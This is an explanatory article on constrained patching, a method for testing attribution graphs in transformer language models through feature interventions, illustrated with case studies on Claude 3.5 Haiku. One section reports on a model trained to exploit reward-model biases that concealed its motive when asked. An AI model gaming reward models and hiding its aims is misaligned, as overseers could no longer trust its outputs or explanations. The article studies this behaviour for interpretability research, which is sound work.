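# Constrained patching for testing attribution graphs in language models

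## What an attribution graph claims and why it needs testing

Constrained patching is a way to test explanations of how a language model arrives at its output. Researchers change chosen quantities inside the model, hold certain others fixed, and record what happens in the rest of the network. The explanations they test are called attribution graphs. Each graph is a diagram for a single prompt, in which nodes mostly represent concepts active inside the model and arrows represent the effect of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes both the graphs and the patching technique, using mainly a small 18-layer research model at the AI company Anthropic. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

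Researchers compute an attribution graph on a modified version of the language model, in which they have replaced some components with ones that are easier to interpret. This version can produce the same output as the original model through a different mechanism, so researchers need to test the graph against the original model.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

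A layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write its work as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both parts only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

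Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer consists of several heads, and each head works in two steps. It first computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. It then passes the content of those positions through a fixed linear map and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Researchers call the parts of the head that perform these steps the QK circuit and the OV circuit, respectively, after the matrices involved. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but copying with a given pattern is linear.

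An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. The values after the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and they seem like the natural place to start working out what the model computes.

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that each activates on several apparently unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) show a neuron that adds the token "John" when a prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or who wrote the fourth Gospel. A common explanation is superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. Neurons also rarely have an activation of zero (Hanna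 and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*), so a reader can rule out few of them on any given token.

It is again an open question how serious this problem is. The "John" neuron has the same output in both contexts, and Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in one large open model have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic. In 2025 the Anthropic group took a more pessimistic view and looked for units other than neurons.

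### Transcoders

A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP. It learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking for what the passages of text that activate it most strongly have in common, and they can often find it. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random transcoder features, without knowing whether each feature came from a transcoder or a rival method. They judged 41 interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 not interpretable.

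Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates on a given residual stream, and at least one decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to an MLP output. The activation scales the decoder vector, so a feature adds four times as much at activation 4 as at activation 1.

Dunefsky and colleagues used per-layer transcoders, in which each transcoder imitates one MLP. The features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the kind that Ameisen and colleagues used, read from the residual stream at one layer and write to that layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers, with a separate decoder vector for each. Two equations define it. The first gives the activations of the features at layer ℓ:

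a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, the rows of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) are the encoder vectors, and JumpReLU is a function that leaves a number alone if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The second equation gives the CLT's reconstruction ŷ(ℓ) of the true MLP output y(ℓ):

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

For example, the columns of W_dec(2→ℓ) are the decoder vectors through which layer-2 features write to layer ℓ. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and y, summed over layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

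Letting features write to several layers shortens the explanations. Models often strengthen the same information at layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in the per-layer graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed them all into features at layer 1.

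The substitute is still imperfect. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues say that using per-layer transcoders or even raw neurons instead of a CLT would also give useful graphs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since traced circuits directly on neurons.

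### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model that runs on any prompt. Its errors accumulate, however, because earlier reconstructions distort the input to each layer. To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs in two ways.

To compute the replacement model's error terms, the researchers run the underlying model on the prompt and subtract the CLT's reconstruction from the true MLP output at every layer and position. They then add each difference back as a constant. If one component of an MLP output is 5.0 and the reconstruction gives 4.4, the error term is 0.6. With these corrections, the replacement model's activations and logits match the underlying model's exactly on that prompt, but the constants would be wrong for another prompt.

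The local replacement model also freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. A normalization denominator is a measure of the residual stream's size, by which the model divides the stream before passing it to a layer. Attention patterns and denominators normally depend nonlinearly on the residual stream. With both frozen, only linear operations connect one feature's output to the next feature's input, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct effect on the input of any later feature. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold.

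### Reading the graph

The attribution graph is a map of these linear effects. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the effect on the target of one unit of that activation. To get w(s→t), one follows each of the source's decoder vectors along every linear path to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and through the copying step of attention heads, and adds up the results. For a CLT feature the sum takes in everything it writes from its own layer up to the layer just before the target. If a layer-2 feature contributes 0.3 per unit of activation through its layer-2 decoder vector and 0.2 through its layer-3 decoder vector, its weight on a layer-4 feature is 0.5.

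Suppose that this layer-4 feature has four incoming edges:

| Source | Activation a_s | w(s→t) | Edge weight A(s→t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer-2 feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Layer-3 feature | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Input token | | | 0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.1 |

Tokens and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their edges are single numbers. The edges add up to 1.8, which is the target's preactivation, the value that goes into JumpReLU. This is above the threshold of 1.0, so the target activates at 1.8. Without the layer-2 feature, the sum would be −0.2 and the target would stay at zero. The graph therefore implies that removing that feature would turn the target off, and longer chains of edges imply predictions about later features and outputs.

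Real graphs are far larger, with up to millions of edges even for short prompts. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. With default settings, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes. In one of the paper's examples, the 18-layer model completes the acronym of a made-up organization, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but they are grouped into one node because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues do this grouping by hand and concede that it is somewhat subjective.

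The graph has two kinds of gap. The first comes from error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced backwards stops there. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node at the scrambled tokens was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from. The second comes from freezing the attention patterns. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

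### Equal outputs, different mechanisms

A graph can also be complete and still wrong about the underlying model, which is harder to notice. The exact match between the two models is not evidence that the graph is right, because the error terms guarantee the match. A badly trained transcoder would also match exactly, with larger error terms.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and differs from it elsewhere. The functions x² and 6x − 9 have the same value, 9, and the same slope at x = 3, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 51. Checking only x = 3 would not distinguish them. An uncorrected comparison on a single prompt is not much more informative, because two models can produce the same word by different steps.

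Without error terms, the CLT's features alone often fail to reproduce even the underlying model's output. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model with their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the underlying model's on 50% of prompts. They took the prompts from pretraining-style text and, to exclude trivial predictions, kept only those that the underlying model got right with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure therefore doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy.

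There are also concrete reasons to suspect that the underlying model's mechanisms differ from those in the graph. In the per-layer graph of the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this, so if the underlying model works that way, the shorter explanation is unfaithful to it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report by researchers from several laboratories, raise a similar worry about addition. Other work suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show what look like lookup tables. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many features in open-source transcoders are close copies of single neurons, while the rest vary between training runs and do not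 match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. This mismatch bears directly on a graph's edges, which describe how one node responds to another.

So an attribution graph is a hypothesis, and interventions in the underlying model supply the test.

The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation during one run, usually with its value from another run, and lets the change affect later computation. Nanda gives an example in *Attribution Patching* using the small language model GPT-2 Small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the altered prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer becomes "John". The experimenter runs the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs the altered prompt up to a chosen layer, overwrites the residual stream at one position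 with its stored value, and lets the run continue. If the logit of "Mary" now exceeds that of "John", the patched activation was enough to flip the answer.

Nanda repeats this patch at every layer and position. In early layers it works at the giver's name and in late layers at the final token, with the switch around layers 7 and 8. This shows where the information about who gave the bag is located, but not what the model computes from it. Patching a whole residual stream is too coarse to test an attribution graph's claims about individual features and the steps between them. Patching a single CLT feature is also difficult, because the feature writes to many layers and what it writes at one layer can change the output of the MLPs in later layers.

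## How a constrained patch works and what it can test

Constrained patching avoids this difficulty by fixing the MLP outputs in a range of layers before the patched run. The researcher first computes what each of those outputs would be if the feature contributed more, less or nothing. The outputs stay at the computed values during the run, so only the MLPs after the range can respond to the change.

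### The procedure

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate a version that multiplies a feature's activation by a steering factor M. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt. Store every MLP output y(ℓ) and every attention pattern, and use the transcoder to get the activation a_s of each feature.
2. Choose a feature s (or several), a value of M, and a patching range, which is the set of layers in which to apply the change.
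3. For each layer ℓ in the range, compute a new MLP output at the feature's token position:

   ỹ(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a_s · d_s(ℓ)

Here d_s(ℓ) is the decoder vector through which the feature writes to layer ℓ. With several features, add a term for each.
4. Run the model again, clamping the MLP outputs in the range to these values. MLP outputs at other positions in the range keep their stored values, and all attention patterns stay fixed from the original run.
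5. After the last layer of the range, called the intervention layer, let the model's own MLPs compute their outputs from the altered residual stream. Record the logits, and apply the transcoder's encoder to the new residual stream to see which features have changed.

The factor is M − 1 because the stored output already contains the feature's contribution once. Setting M to 0 subtracts that contribution, M = −1 subtracts it twice, and M = 2 adds a second copy. The rest of the stored output stays the same, including the part the transcoder did not reconstruct. For example, if one component of an MLP output is 5.0 and the transcoder reconstructs 4.4 of it, including 1.2 from the feature, then removing the feature leaves 3.8, which still includes the reconstruction error of 0.6.

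Multiplication can't switch on a feature that is inactive on the prompt, because its activation is zero. Researchers instead choose an activation for the feature and add that activation times d_s(ℓ) to each stored output.

A constrained patch fixes the MLP outputs inside the range, but other features' activations can still change. Suppose the source feature is in layer 1 and the range covers layers 1 to 5. A feature in layer 3 reads an altered residual stream, so its measured activation can change. Normally this would also change the MLP outputs at layers 3, 4 and 5, but the clamp prevents that. From layer 6 onwards, the model's own MLPs compute the outputs and the transcoder is used only for measurement, so the source feature's decoder vectors for those layers go unused.

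Attention patterns are frozen, but the heads keep copying whatever content is now at the positions they attend to, so a change at one token can still reach later tokens.

### Double counting

Ameisen and colleagues reject the simpler method of running the model once and subtracting the feature's contribution at each layer, because it can count the same effect twice. A toy model shows how this can happen.

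Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 0, with one token position and no attention. MLP 1 writes 2. MLP 2 writes half the stream's value, which is 1. MLP 3 writes ReLU(stream − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The stream is now at 3, so MLP 3 writes 2 and the stream ends at 5.

The transcoder has a feature A in layer 1 with activation 2 and decoder weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three layers. A therefore accounts for all of the output of MLP 1 (2 × 1) and MLP 2 (2 × 0.5), and none of the output of MLP 3. Without the MLP 1 output that A represents, MLP 2 would have had no input to halve and MLP 3 would have stayed below its threshold, so the correct result of removing A is 0.

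| Intervention | MLP 1 | MLP 2 | MLP 3 | Final stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Subtract A's contribution during a live run | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Clamp layers 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp layers 1–3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the live run, MLP 2 already outputs 0 because its input is gone, so subtracting A's layer-2 contribution as well pushes the stream to −1. Such errors can compound over many layers. Clamping layers 1–2 avoids this error because MLP 2 is not recomputed and the subtraction starts from its stored output of 1. Clamping layers 1–3 causes a different error. A writes nothing to layer 3, so MLP 3 stays at its stored value of 2, although it would have switched off if it had been recomputed.

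Patching layer 1 alone would also have given 0 here, since MLP 2 only passes on what MLP 1 wrote. If MLP 2 instead wrote its 1 regardless of MLP 1, patching layer 1 alone would leave the stream at 1, while live subtraction would correctly give 0. The transcoder could still learn the same feature A if the two outputs always occurred together. Clamping layers 1–2 gives 0 in both cases, so the researcher doesn't need to know whether MLP 2's write depended on MLP 1's.

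### Where the range should end

The toy model also shows why the intervention layer matters. A range that ends too early leaves out some of what the feature writes, and one that ends too late hides the model's reaction. If the range includes every layer, all MLP outputs are fixed, so the experiment can't test how the MLPs respond.

No single range captures a feature's entire effect. A feature in layer 1 of an 18-layer model may write to every later layer. If the range ends at layer 5, the patch changes what the feature writes up to that layer, and its later contributions change only if the model's own MLPs happen to respond with the same change. If the range ends at layer 15, the patch covers most of the contributions but leaves only three layers in which they can have further effects.

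Changing a whole supernode adds a further constraint, because its features are often in different layers. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making attribution graphs and intervening on features. In one demonstration on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, they patch two groups of features over layers 16 to 21. They chose this range because it is late enough for all of the features to have an effect. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several end layers and keep the one with the largest effect.

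### What the procedure guarantees

Some of the effects that researchers observe in these experiments follow from the arithmetic. Take an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t, and let the range run from the source's layer to the target's. The target reads the residual stream just before its own layer's MLP, so every MLP output between the two features is clamped. Each of these outputs has changed by (M − 1) · a_s · d_s(ℓ), and only the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry that change to the target. Both are linear. Let J(ℓ→t) be the linear map from layer ℓ to the target, and e_t the target's encoder vector. The change in the target's preactivation h_t is then

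Δh_t = Σ (M − 1) · a_s · d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t = (M − 1) · A(s→t)

where the sum runs over the layers from the source up to the one before the target. Apart from the factor M − 1, this is the formula for the edge weight in the attribution graph.

In the earlier example, a layer-2 feature contributed 2.0 to the layer-4 feature's preactivation of 1.8. Removing the layer-2 feature with a range of layers 2–4 lowers the preactivation by 2.0, to −0.2, exactly as the graph implied. This match is guaranteed because the prediction and the patch use the same vectors. It would hold even with a badly trained transcoder or random decoder vectors.

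The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when researchers compute the edges, they stop gradients from flowing through intermediate MLP outputs, so that an edge contains only the direct influence of one feature on another. Clamping blocks the same indirect routes in the forward direction.

With a shorter range, the agreement is no longer guaranteed. If the range in the example covers only layer 2, the patch removes the 1.2 (4 × 0.3) that the source contributes through its layer-2 decoder vector. The other 0.8 came through layer 3, where the real MLP now recomputes its output. The target falls to −0.2 only if that MLP responds as the transcoder implies.

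The equation also assumes fixed normalization denominators. The attribution graph freezes them, but Ameisen and colleagues mention freezing only the attention patterns in their interventions. If the model recomputes the denominators, a patch that changes the size of the residual stream also rescales everything the target reads. Suppose M is 0.75, so that the target should fall from 1.8 to 1.3. If the patch shrinks the denominator by 10%, the target ends at about 1.44 (ignoring any constant term in its encoder). Shrinking it by 30% would turn the expected fall into a slight rise, to 1.86. The guarantee is therefore exact only when the denominators are frozen. Otherwise it is approximate, and least reliable for large patches.

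### What is left to test

Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → token, where each feature excites the next and C raises the token's logit. A researcher inhibits A, with a range that ends at B's layer. B's fall follows directly from the patch, so Ameisen and colleagues look at whether C and the token respond as the graph implies, because those effects have to pass through MLPs that the patch hasn't fixed.

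Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why effects after the intervention layer can differ from the graph. First, mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect. For instance, inhibiting A might activate a component that was inactive in the original run and that compensates for the loss. Second, the indirect effect may not exist in the underlying model. The transcoder may have learned that B activates C, while the model produces C's contribution by some other route. In that case the patch would lower B and leave C unchanged, which would count against the graph.

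Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. A change in output, such as from "Austin" to "Sacramento", is simple to interpret without a feature label, and the way the patch clamps earlier features doesn't distort it. A change in C is harder to interpret because C is a unit of the transcoder, and its label may be too coarse or wrong.

A changed output still doesn't confirm every step of the chain, because A may also write directly in the direction that raises the token's logit. Inhibiting A would then lower the logit even if B and C had no influence on it.

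Hanna and Ameisen ran into this problem with the Qwen-3 family of open models. When the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", the larger models continue with "an", apparently because they already represent the word "accountant". The "accountant" features might activate other features that choose between "a" and "an", or they might raise the logit of "an" directly. To find out, Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features while freezing all the model's other features, which leaves only direct effects. Removing the features now did less harm than before, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped, so direct effects alone couldn't explain the original results. Unlike constrained patching, this "direct-effects" intervention holds all other features fixed. Running both on the same features separates the direct part of an effect from the rest.

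### Why attention stays frozen

Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so Ameisen and colleagues freeze them in their interventions too. If attention could shift during the patch, a mismatch might come from that shift, which the graph doesn't model, rather than from wrong edges.

Freezing attention can make the experiment miss part of what a feature does. Ameisen and colleagues discuss a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B". They found features that activate on the correct option and suspect that these work by drawing the model's attention to it. If so, freezing attention would prevent this, and a patch on these features could show little effect even though the model depends on them.

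Freezing the attention weights can lose some of a patch's effect, but how much is uncertain in general. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that freezing them preserved 0.90 of the effect when a patch replaced the whole residual stream at a position with its value from another run. It also cites work by Cheng and colleagues on steering models towards or away from refusing requests, in which freezing attention reduced performance by only 8.83%. But *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that when an intervention swaps only a learned part of the residual stream, the effects outside the intended route run largely through attention. A transcoder feature is also a learned direction, though researchers train it to reconstruct MLP outputs rather than to produce a particular effect. I expect the loss to vary a lot between features, so the 0.90 figure is weak evidence about any one of them.

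### Comparison with other kinds of patching

Constrained patching is closely related to three other methods. The table compares where each method gets its new value, what it changes, what the model then recomputes, and whether attention patterns can change.

| Technique | New value | What changes | What is recomputed | Can attention change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | Usually from another run | Any activation, from one neuron to the whole residual stream at a position | Everything downstream | Yes |
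| Path patching | From a run on another prompt | One component's effect on chosen receivers | MLPs and normalization on the way to the receivers, then everything after them | Yes, from the receivers on |
| Constrained patching | Original activation times M, or a chosen value | A feature's contribution to MLP outputs in the range | MLPs after the range | No |
| Iterative patching | The same, followed by values from the transcoder | The feature's contribution and those of features it affects | Transcoder features in the range, then MLPs after it | No |

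Activation patching usually inserts a value that the model itself produced, whereas constrained patching often uses values that could never occur naturally. A feature's activation is never negative, so multiplying it by −1 puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce through that feature. But researchers often need negative factors to change the output noticeably. Constrained patching has the advantage of letting them target one feature without finding a second prompt that differs in just the right way.

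Path patching is closer in purpose, because it also tests a connection between two parts of a model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) uses it to study how attention heads in GPT-2 Small affect one another. The experimenters change the output of one head, the sender, to its value on another prompt and freeze the outputs of all other heads. They record the resulting values at the chosen receivers, such as the inputs to a later head, then insert only those values in a final run on the original prompt. Freezing the other heads removes every path that passes through one of them, much as clamping removes paths through MLPs in the range. But the receiver can be the part of a head that determines where it attends, so path patching can test explanations of attention that constrained patching cannot.

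Iterative patching also uses transcoder features, but it doesn't clamp the effects of changing them. After changing a feature, the researcher recomputes the features that read from the altered layers, lets those change further features, and puts the resulting residual stream back into the model at the end of the range. This captures knock-on effects inside the range, at least as the transcoder represents them. Ameisen and colleagues still prefer constrained patching for testing graphs because it makes a more precise change and avoids the errors that build up from repeatedly converting the residual stream into features and back.

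Iterative patching is also circular, because it relies on the transcoder for the knock-on effects within the patched range, which the experiment is supposed to check. Suppose that in the toy model a feature B stands in for MLP 3. Iterative patching over all three layers removes A and then recomputes B. If B is accurate, it switches off and the stream ends at 0, as it should. If B is badly trained and stays active at 1.5, the stream ends at 1.5. A constrained patch of layers 1–2 gives 0 in both cases, because the real MLP 3 determines the result.

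Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained and direct-effects patching as alternatives. Two experiments that set the same feature to the same value can therefore give different results if they use different methods.

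## Case studies: what happened when features were changed

### An acronym in the 18-layer model

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". According to the attribution graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each excite features for saying that word's first letter in its position in the acronym, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These excite "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG".

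Ameisen and colleagues tested an attribution graph by patching one supernode at a time with a steering factor of −1 and measuring how much of its original activation every other supernode kept. Inhibiting the features for a word lowered the activation of the features for its first letter. Inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered the activation of "Say DA_", as expected if it depends on both.

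In the graph, the "Analytics" features affect the output mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. If the patching range starts at layer 1 and its end moves later, the effect on the logit should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink. Ameisen and colleagues ran this sweep for each "Analytics" feature separately, with a large steering factor. They attribute the decline to the clamp, which by then also covers the "say" features. Any range that ends late enough will show some decline, but the layer where the decline begins is more informative because it can be predicted from the graph.

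Inhibiting the "say _A" supernode at a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the logit, and a clear effect required a factor of −5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that "say _A" contains a single feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and that it affects the output indirectly, through "say DA_". This explanation is reasonable, but if researchers can strengthen the inhibition until they see an effect, only a quite irrelevant supernode would fail the test.

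A second experiment on the same model tested whether a patch would leave certain features mostly unchanged. The model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence, and the graph shows two parallel paths to that answer. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, and the other from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball. If the paths are parallel, inhibiting one should lower the "basketball" logit but leave the other path mostly unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern when they inhibited either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode. A patch that damaged the model more generally would probably have weakened the other path too.

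### Addition

For 36+59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku again shows parallel routes. Some features track the approximate size of the sum (near 92), while others determine from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5, and together they produce 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "ends in 6" features, the ones-digit route collapsed, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with confidence. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. One possible explanation for the 98 is that the model, having lost the 6, added 9 to itself, got 18 and kept the 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

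Both results are consistent with a weaker claim, that the model handles rough size and the ones digit through separate routes. Each patch changed the ones digit and left the tens digit at 9. The reverse experiment also supports this claim, because inhibiting the features for the rough size of either number suppressed the size route without affecting the ones-digit route.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic, in a list of academic references where the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the answer, 1995, ends in 5. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through later "sum" features was strong enough to change the prediction. Replacing it with the lookup feature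 for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is better evidence than the 98 in the first experiment because the researchers chose the replacement for the digit it should produce, and because the effect depended on later features, so the patch did not guarantee it.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at 98% probability. It could have memorized the answer or first inferred that the state is Texas. The attribution graph contains the two-step route, in which "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, and these combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contains a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

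Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features at a factor of −2. With "Dallas" inhibited, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features fell to 0% of their original activation, while the other groups stayed at 88% or more. The leading outputs became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are state capitals but of the wrong states. With "capital" inhibited, the top output was "Texas" (66%), so the model still identified the state but no longer followed the instruction to name its capital.

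These results fit the graph, but many patches could stop a model from saying "Austin". A stricter test is to predict the new answer. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and collected the "California" features that became active. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited "Texas" at −2 and added the "California" features at twice their activation on the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with four other places:

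| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | Top output | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps produced five correct capitals, which is hard to explain unless the model uses something like a "which place" slot between the city and the answer. They don't exclude a shortcut from "California" features directly to "Sacramento", but the inhibition results make it unlikely that this is the whole mechanism. If the place features alone determined the answer, inhibiting the "capital" features should not have changed it to "Texas".

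The features for the three places that are not US states had to be injected at four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. Alternatively, at 8× the injected features may push the output towards their own capital more directly, with less help from the rest of the circuit. We can't tell from the probabilities alone which explanation is right.

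### Planned rhymes

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The graph shows features for both "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the second line begins. This suggests that the model picks candidate rhymes first, then writes towards one of them.

With the line fixed up to its last word, the model chose "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19%. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at −10, "habit" rose to 95%. When the model rewrote the whole line under suppression, "rabbit" endings fell from 22% to 2%, but "habit" endings also fell, from 34% to 26%, and more lines ended in "it". Suppressing both planned words and injecting a "green" feature made 73% of lines end in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

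The "green" intervention worked at the newline but at none of the other tokens tested. This is a useful control, because if the injected vector were just strong enough to force the model to output the word, it should have worked at least as well closer to the end of the line.

To test whether the effect was general, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That figure may be slightly too high, because one of the lines they list as a success ends in "hare". The random sample makes this the least selective of the case-study results. It shows that these features can steer the end of a line, but not that the model plans in most poems. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder lacked the right features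 or because the model wasn't planning.

A medical example shows the same kind of substitution as "rabbit" and "habit". Asked what to check in a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, the model suggests checking for visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. The graph also contains features for biliary disease, a competing diagnosis. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested checking for decreased appetite, a symptom of biliary disease.

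### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a version of the model that another team had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The training documents described supposed biases of reward models, including a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model wrote such verses without being directly trained to, and concealed its motive when asked.

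The transcoder had features for these biases, and the graph linked them to the extra verse. Inhibiting them cut the probability of the verse from about 48% to about 12%. In another conversation, about law schools, the model ended with an irrelevant appeal to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 samples and an appeal to vote in 56%. After the same kind of patch, these rates fell to 6% and 0%.

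In a third example, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, another of the listed biases. The graph showed only a weak path from the bias features, and stronger paths from ordinary cooking features that had apparently learned to promote chocolate directly. Negative steering on the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A strong patch can therefore flip an output even through a minor path, so the flip doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on that path.

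### Results that did not fit

In the multilingual case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "antonym" features at −5 and injected "synonym" features from an English prompt at 6 times their activation on that prompt. The model then produced a suitable synonym in each language, such as "little" in English. The synonym overtook the antonym only when the injected features reached about 4 times their activation on the synonym prompt.

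Changing "small" to "hot" in the same sentences needed only 1.5 times the natural activation, so the method doesn't always require strong factors. Attention may explain the difference. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "antonym" features seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, which they describe as a kind of counterexample to their approach. When attention is frozen, a patch on these features can only work through other routes.

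The experiments on refusing to answer had a clearer failure. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it can't find a record of him. In the graph, "can't answer" features are active by default, "unknown name" features strengthen them, and features for known people or known answers suppress them. Several patches supported this. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and inhibiting them in a prompt about Michael Jordan sometimes produced words like "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse.

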